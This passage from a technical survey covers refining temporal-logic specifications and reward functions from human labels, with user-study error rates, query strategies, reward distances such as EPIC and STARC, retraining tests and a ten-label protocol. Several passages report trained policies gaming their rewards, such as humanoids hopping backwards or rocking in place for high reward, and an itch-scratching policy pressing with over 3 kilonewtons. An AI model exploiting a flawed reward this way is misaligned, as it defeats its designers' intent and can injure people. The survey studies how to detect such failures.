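| Recorded runs, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from checked runs over reading alone, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about −6 to +16 percentage points.

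The overall score was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but this test had only two possible answers. Assuming people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew 30% of the answers in this study and 18% in the earlier one.

Recording runs can encourage a wrong approval. Three winning runs do not rule out a losing one, just as three positive traces do not identify a formula. In the group without checks, people who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have recorded runs that satisfied it. They understood what the specification allowed but had not found the run that exposed the fault. One participant used a better strategy by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

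The specifications in both studies were much longer than the robot's candidates, at 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and 43 to 97 in the second. Neither study found a significant effect of length on accuracy, but a formula of four or six nodes may still be easier to check.

### Judging single traces

People do better when they only have to judge one trace. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students in a logic course and researchers who knew LTL to judge whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas, and to translate formulas into English and vice versa. The error rates for traces below are the number of errors that Greenman and colleagues classified divided by the number of answers.

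| Participants | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, written survey | 12% wrong | 23% wrong | 47% wrong |
| 29 researchers, written survey | 3% wrong | 15% wrong | 28% wrong |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 14% wrong | 24% wrong | 47% wrong |

Nearly half of the classified errors on traces came from one misconception, that p U q can hold even if q never happens. Someone who believes this would think that ¬w U g allows the robot to stay dry and never reach the goal. People also misread formulas without a temporal operator as if they contained "always" or "eventually". They might read ¬w, which only forbids wet floor at the start, as "never touch wet floor" and approve it. Showing the formula to the robot's owner would therefore risk errors on the points where the candidates differ. To judge whether ∅∅ is acceptable, the owner only has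 to decide whether the robot may stand still.

An owner who labels runs by their own wishes has no formula to misread, unlike someone applying one, but might miss a puddle or have no settled opinion about it. These studies do not measure how consistently people label the same run on different occasions, so their error rates can only illustrate what might happen in refinement. The next table shows the probability that every label in a sample is right, assuming errors are independent.

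| Chance that a label is wrong | 3 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 74% | 54% |
| 12% | 68% | 28% | 8% |

At the students' error rate, a sample of ten examples has a 72% chance of containing at least one wrong label. If it does, a learner that must fit every label cannot return the intended formula. A learner that tolerates errors may ignore the label that exposed the fault in the specification.

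The errors may also be biased toward acceptance. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues and found signs that people had more trouble recognizing traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it. If people labelling runs are also too ready to accept them, the sample will lack the negative labels a learner needs to correct a specification that is too loose.

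### Proposing a formula and asking for a counterexample

A learner can also choose its questions. Learning theorists distinguish two kinds. A membership query asks whether one trace is acceptable. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed formula is right about every trace and, if it is not, requests a counterexample. Camacho and McIlraith build a learner from equivalence queries alone:

1. Start with no examples and a size limit of one.
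2. Look for a formula within the size limit that fits the examples.
3. If there is none, raise the limit by one and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, propose the formula and ask whether it is right.
5. If it is wrong, add the counterexample and return to step 2. If it is right, stop.

Each proposal is a smallest formula that fits the examples so far, and each counterexample rules out that formula and any others that misclassify the trace. If the loop starts with the robot's three labels instead of no examples, it first proposes ¬w. The owner might object that this formula lets the robot stand still, and might give ∅∅ as a counterexample. The next proposal then has at least four nodes and might be ¬w U g.

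In Camacho and McIlraith's experiments, a program that knew the target formula answered the queries. It searched for a trace that satisfied the target formula but not the proposed one, or the reverse. It converted each of these conditions into an automaton and looked for the shortest path to an accepting state. If neither search found a trace, the two formulas were equivalent.

A person cannot do this because they have no formula for what they want. They would have to consider every possible trace, and in full LTL no finite list of traces is enough to confirm the answer. Participants in the capture-the-flag studies only had to decide whether the specification accepted any losing run, not whether it rejected any winning one. Even so, those in the later study were wrong 35% of the time.

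These errors matter more in a loop, because one wrong approval ends it. With the program as teacher, the formula X p took five counterexamples and p U q took seven, so the teacher had to reject five wrong proposals for the first and seven for the second. A person who wrongly approved each faulty proposal with probability 35%, independently each time, would have a 12% chance of rejecting all five and a 5% chance of rejecting all seven. Short formulas may be easier to judge than the specifications in the study, but a general tendency to approve would lower these chances.

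### Asking about a trace on which two candidates disagree

A computer can do the part that people find hard. Given the candidate formulas, it can use the same automaton method as before to search for a trace that one formula accepts and another rejects. The person then only has to label that trace. Camacho and McIlraith mention such traces as another source of informative examples, and Roy and Huang's learner, described earlier, uses them for its questions.

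Take the five candidates that fit the robot's three original labels. The computer can ask up to three questions:

1. May the robot cross wet floor on its way to the goal, as in ∅{w}{g}? If the owner accepts this, only ¬w and F g ∧ ¬w remain, and a question about ∅∅ separates them.
2. If the owner rejects it, may the robot start at the goal and then move onto wet floor, as in {g}{w}? If so, only ¬w U g remains.
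3. If not, may the robot stay dry and never reach the goal, as in ∅∅? If so, only G¬w remains.

If the owner rejects all three traces, only F g ∧ G¬w is left. The owner answers at most three questions and does not have to read any formulas.

Random questions would usually take much longer. Only one of the 27 three-step traces counted earlier separates F g ∧ ¬w from ¬w U g. In a larger class, a good question divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. The language counted earlier has 14,742 formulas of at most six nodes, so 14 questions would be enough if each answer eliminated half of those left. An even split is not always possible, but a random run eliminates no candidates if they all agree on it.

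The three rejections settle the choice among the five candidates, but other formulas still fit all six labels, including F g ∧ ¬w ∧ X¬w, as noted earlier. One more question would rule that formula out, but one that forbids wet floor at the first three steps would still fit. If formula size is limited, the learner can keep asking questions until all remaining candidates agree on every trace the robot could produce. The remaining formulas are then interchangeable in that environment, and the computer can establish this without anyone having to answer an equivalence query.

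Asking fewer questions also leaves fewer chances for mistakes. With a 12% error rate, the owner answers all three questions correctly 68% of the time, compared with 28% for ten labels. But there is little redundancy to reveal an error. Suppose the owner wants F g ∧ G¬w and makes one mistake:

- Accepting ∅∅ leaves G¬w, and the robot may never move.
- Accepting {g}{w} leaves ¬w U g, which allows wet floor after arrival.
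- Accepting ∅{w}{g} leads to F g ∧ ¬w if the computer stops as soon as one candidate remains. If it asks all three questions anyway, no candidate fits the answers, which reveals that something is wrong.

If the errors are independent slips, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of getting all three right from 68% to 89%, but would require nine labels instead of three. Greenman and colleagues distinguish slips from misconceptions, which lead people to repeat the same mistake. An owner who believes that a wet patch of floor is dry will give the same wrong label three times. A better check is to show the same situation in another way, for instance with the wet patch highlighted.

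A tool should also let the owner say that either answer is fine. The owner may never have considered what happens on wet floor after the robot arrives. An owner forced to choose about {g}{w} would then have to guess, and the learner would eliminate a candidate and treat the guess as a firm requirement.

Harder targets need more questions. In Roy and Huang's example about pickups and deliveries, the learner needed 20 labels even when an error-free program supplied them. A person making independent errors would label all 20 correctly only 54% of the time at the researchers' error rate and 8% at the students'. A learner that treats every answer as final would therefore often rule out the intended formula, even though it chose its questions well.

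## How to measure whether a refined specification generalizes

A designer needs to test a refined specification before relying on it. The tests that need the fewest resources compare its evaluations with additional labels. Tests that need more resources involve training new agents and examining their behavior, which is closer to what the designer cares about.

### Held-out labels

Roy and Huang's check on their learner, described earlier, also works with a person. The designer fixes the formula and has the person label n fresh random traces without seeing the formula's verdicts. The earlier bound on the error rate after a clean test is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The exact limit is the error rate at which all n labels would still agree with the formula 5% of the time:

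ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The last column comes from the corresponding calculation for one disagreement.

| Fresh traces | Limit after no disagreements | 3/n | Limit after one disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.6% |

Ten clean traces are therefore still consistent with an error rate of 26%. Holding back three of the ten original labels for testing is worse, because the learner has less evidence and a clean result rules out only error rates above 63%. A small test can also make a good formula look bad, because at least one of ten labels will often be wrong.

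Comparing the refined formula with the original takes fewer labels, because only traces on which the two disagree can show which is better. Suppose the person labels five such traces, drawn at random, and agrees with the refined formula every time. If neither formula were better on such traces, this would happen with probability 1/32, or about 3%. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the refined formula may still be wrong on traces where the two agree.

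A single accuracy figure can hide the failures that matter, as Robometer's 85% did in the drawer experiments. Luo and colleagues break this figure into a weighted average,

A = λ · A(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that open the wrong drawer. For the arm's initial policy, λ was about 0.17 and A(wrong drawer) was 0.54, so A(other failures) must have been about 0.91. In a second study, Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance, yet the overall figure was still 81%. Separate figures for each type of failure expose the problem, provided that the designer knows which types to look for.

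People can also label only what they can see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for methods that use language models to write and revise reward functions. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on one set of manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on assistive care tasks, where success depends on quantities such as contact force. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

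Even perfect labels cover only the distribution that the traces came from, and training a new policy changes that distribution.

### Checks that need no new labels

Leave-one-out refitting reuses the labels the designer already has. The designer removes one label, refits the formula, checks whether it predicts the removed label, and repeats this for every label.

Suppose a learner keeps the robot's original formula, F g, if it fits the labels, and otherwise returns the smallest formula that does. From the three original labels, it returns ¬w. With either accepted run removed, it still returns ¬w and predicts the missing label correctly. With the rejected run {w}{g} removed, it keeps F g and wrongly accepts that run. The leave-one-out score is two out of three, even though ¬w lets the robot ignore the goal.

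Now suppose the person also rejects ∅∅. The learner returns ¬w U g, which we can take to be what the owner intends.

| Label removed | Formula from the other three | Prediction for the removed trace |
|---|---|---|
| ∅{g}, accepted | XX g | reject (wrong) |
| ∅∅{g}, accepted | ¬w U g | accept (right) |
| {w}{g}, rejected | F g | accept (wrong) |
| ∅∅, rejected | ¬w | accept (wrong) |

The right formula scores one out of four, worse than the wrong formula did. Leave-one-out measures how well the labels predict one another. A learner that chooses its questions well tries to make each label exclude something that no other label excludes, and removing such a label readmits whatever it alone excluded. Leave-one-out also cannot test a requirement that none of the labels bear on. It is more useful for finding the labels that the formula depends on. Those runs are worth showing to the person again,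 because a mistake in labeling even one of them changes the result.

The learner can also list every formula that still fits the labels and measure how often these formulas disagree. Of the 27 three-step traces, the robot's five candidates all accept 7, all reject 9 and disagree on 11, so the labels leave 41% of these traces undecided.

As with the pessimistic learner described earlier, a verdict shared by every formula that fits the examples is guaranteed to be right only if the labels are correct and the class contains the intended formula. With the template F g ∧ G(condition), only one formula fit, so there was no disagreement, but that formula was wrong when the owner wanted ¬w U g.

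The same issue arises when language models write formulas from plain English. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects four candidate formulas by running two models at two levels of randomness each. The system converts the candidates into automata, finds traces on which they differ, has a language model judge those traces, and asks for revised formulas. The first four candidates were equivalent for 86.7% of a set of short robot instructions, but for only 25.0% of the sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words.

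The system stops when all four candidates agree, even though they may share a mistake. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because, in their tests, the models were much more likely to be right together than wrong together. But two samples from one model are not independent, and agreement does not show which reading of an ambiguous sentence its author meant. The system's formula matched the reference for 75.8% of one set of synthetic sentences, and for 100% after the researchers removed sentences in which words such as "first" had two readings.

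### Distance from a known formula

Researchers who choose the target formula can use the automaton method described earlier to check whether the learned formula is equivalent to it. Saha and colleagues scored their system this way, and it reached 96.4% on the robot instructions after they removed or rewrote the ambiguous ones. The test is exact, but a formula that is wrong about one rare trace gets the same score as one that is wrong about half of all traces.

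Graded measures count traces up to a fixed length. One is the share of all traces that exactly one of the two formulas accepts. Another is the Jaccard distance, which divides the same count by the number of traces that at least one formula accepts, so it ignores traces that both reject. The table compares four candidates with the intended formula, ¬w U g, on the 27 three-step traces. The last column assumes that the robot starts on dry floor, a wet patch lies on the shortest route, and episodes end at the goal.

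| Refined formula | Traces misjudged | Jaccard distance | What training can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| F g ∧ ¬w | 1 | 0.07 | the robot crosses the wet patch |
| ¬w | 5 | 0.28 | any behaviour at all |
| F g ∧ G¬w | 6 | 0.46 | the robot takes a dry route to the goal |
| G¬w | 7 | 0.50 | the robot stands still |

F g ∧ ¬w is by far the closest by either measure, but it lets the robot do what the owner objected to. F g ∧ G¬w is much further away, but it trains the right behaviour because these episodes end on arrival.

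The measured distance between two specifications also depends on the limit on trace length. For example, F g ∧ ¬w and ¬w U g agree on every two-step trace, but disagree on 3.7% of three-step traces, 10% of five-step traces and 16% of ten-step traces. A distance is therefore hard to interpret if it is reported without the trace length. Saha and colleagues, who use the Jaccard distance inside their system, raise the length limit until the distance stops changing.

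### Judging one violating trace

Outside such experiments, nobody has the true formula. Saha and colleagues therefore checked their formulas for the driving code in a way that requires little human effort. For each formula, a program found a shortest trace that violates it. Two of the researchers judged whether that trace also broke the law as written, answering yes only if they were sure, and a third settled disagreements. The system produced non-trivial formulas for 106 of 108 sections. The majority judged that the trace broke the law for 89 of those 106 (84%).

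A correct formula will pass this check, but an incorrect one can pass too. If the trace the formula rejected is actually legal, the formula is wrong. If it is illegal, the person has confirmed only one of the formula's rejections and none of its acceptances. The check can therefore catch a formula that is too strict, but not one that is only too loose.

All five of the robot's candidates would pass. For each, a shortest violating trace is the single step {w}, which the owner would also reject because it never reaches the goal. The designer's faulty original, F g, would pass for the same reason.

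A formula that Saha and colleagues present as a good example has this kind of gap. The law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and remain stopped until it has passed. The formula requires the driver to stop at the roadside "eventually" and stay there until the vehicle is no longer approaching. A driver who keeps going until the ambulance has passed and then stops briefly satisfies the formula. A person would have to see a trace that the formula accepts to notice this. Saha and colleagues suggest adding more traces of both kinds in future evaluations.

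### Distances between reward functions

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best policy the same, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Better distance measures first remove differences, such as scale, that don't affect how policies are ranked.

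EPIC, which Gleave and co-authors proposed in 2020, removes potential shaping by replacing each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and γ is the discount factor. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over random transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposites.

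Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore how a reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action. One version replaces each reward by its expected value over those outcomes, adjusted by a value function V that gives the expected future return of a fixed policy:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

A STARC distance then scales both results to length one and measures how far apart they are. This distance is provably zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically. It also provably gives upper and lower bounds, up to constant factors, on the worst regret from optimizing one reward function instead of the other, where regret is measured as a share of the range of possible returns.

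EPIC also has a regret bound, but it scales with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns. Shaping can make the rewards huge without changing what any policy can gain, so a small EPIC distance may allow a large loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance.

The distances can be hard to interpret. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task, two reward functions that differed only by shaping came out 0.90 apart on a scale from 0 to 2, although their true distance was 0. The estimates still put the alternatives in the expected order. A moderate distance is also weak evidence of similarity, because unrelated reward functions are not at the far end of the scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement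 Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts almost all pairs near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its formula gives 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, considers such distances well suited to cases where the true rewards are known, because they don't require training a policy. This advantage is smaller for STARC because computing the value functions can take about as much work as learning a policy, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out.

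A STARC distance is also specific to one environment. The two puddle rewards described earlier have a STARC distance of zero in the original building, but they differ on the corridor once the puddle grows. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work.

All these comparisons assume the reference is right. In BIRD's tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned comparable rewards on the walking and crawling tasks.

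### Training new policies from scratch

Retraining tests whether a specification can produce good policies on its own. The designer freezes the specification, trains new policies on it from random starting weights, and judges their behaviour by the true reward or by people's labels. A good policy from the refinement process doesn't show this, because the reward function kept changing in response to that policy's behaviour.

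McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) established this concern in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned rewards for a simulated running robot from 2,000 comparisons, with a program giving the answers. They varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With the most training, nearly all the compared segments showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the new policies probably did worse because these comparisons provided little information about the clumsy behaviour with which a new policy begins.

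A different failure occurred in a grid world with two rooms. The true reward favoured staying in one room, and the original policy rarely visited the other. When a single neural network supplied the reward, it sometimes assigned high rewards to cells in the rarely visited room. Some new policies then did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

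Reward distance and retraining can also give conflicting results. In a smaller grid, the EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but newly trained policies performed as well as before. The tasks were simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work at larger scale.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later adopted the retraining test described earlier, citing this fragility as their reason. Luo and colleagues also used the test, repeating their drawer experiment with further training runs and from a second initial policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose again, though the increase was smaller with the second policy. These runs started from trained policies, not from scratch.

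They also counted every attempt that opened the wrong drawer further, even if it also opened the right one. The share of such attempts rose by 15.7 percentage points under Robometer, while the share of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. A retraining test that records only success or failure would not have shown this difference.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm instead of the specification. Training a comparison policy on a trusted reward helps to separate the two, but such a reward may not exist outside a simulator. Good results from a few runs are also limited evidence. By the same calculation as for held-out traces, five good policies out of five are still consistent with a failure rate of 45% among future training runs.

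### Changing the environment

New policies in the same environment can succeed for the wrong reasons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward function learned in a simple grid world from the true rewards along an expert's path. It matched the true reward there but gave very different values in a changed version of the grid. Policies trained on the learned and true rewards still earned almost identical returns in both versions. But in a grid containing an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would attract the agent to that object.

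Testing in one changed environment may thus reveal nothing, so the designer should choose changes under which the remaining candidates lead to different behaviour. For the robot, a wet patch on the shortest route, with a dry detour available, distinguishes F g ∧ ¬w from ¬w U g. These tests can still miss failures that occur only under changes nobody thought to try.

Research on "generalization" in this field often tests whether one policy can carry out formulas it has not seen in training, rather than whether a refined specification generalizes. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) provides 19 environment variants for this test, in which robots must visit or avoid coloured regions in the order a formula prescribes. The benchmark treats each formula as correct and measures whether the agent satisfies it, so a policy could score perfectly on F g ∧ ¬w and still cross the wet floor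 every time.

### A protocol for ten labels

A designer who has refined a formula from ten labels can combine these tests as follows.

1. **Fit.** Write down the original formula, the class of formulas and the learner's order of preference before looking at the labels. Fit all ten labels and hold none back.
2. **Recheck.** Refit ten times, leaving out one label each time. If leaving out a label changes the formula's meaning, show the person that run again in a different view.
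3. **Question.** List the other formulas that fit, first in the chosen class and then in a wider one. Ask about up to ten traces on which they disagree and which the environment can produce. Accept "either is fine" as an answer.
4. **Inspect.** Freeze the formula. Show the person a shortest trace that the old formula accepted and the new one rejects, a shortest trace for the reverse if there is one, and a shortest trace that both accept.
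5. **Retrain.** Train five policies from scratch, for as many steps as the final agent will receive. Include at least one changed environment in which the old and new formulas call for different behaviour.
6. **Test.** Draw six runs at random from each policy and have the person label all 30 without seeing the formula's verdicts. If every label agrees with the formula, its error rate on these policies' runs is at most 9.5% with 95% confidence.
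7. **Repeat if necessary.** After a disagreement, check the label. If it stands, add the run to the sample, return to step 1 and draw new test runs next time. A designer who plans up to three rounds should divide the 5% risk by three, which raises the limit after a clean test from 9.5% to 12.8%.
8. **Record.** Keep the environment, training algorithm and number of steps with the result, and repeat steps 5 and 6 when any of them changes.

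One round takes about 40 labels beyond the original ten. If the person will label only ten more traces, these should come from newly trained policies, because a single label can expose a mistake in the specification that a policy exploits in every run.
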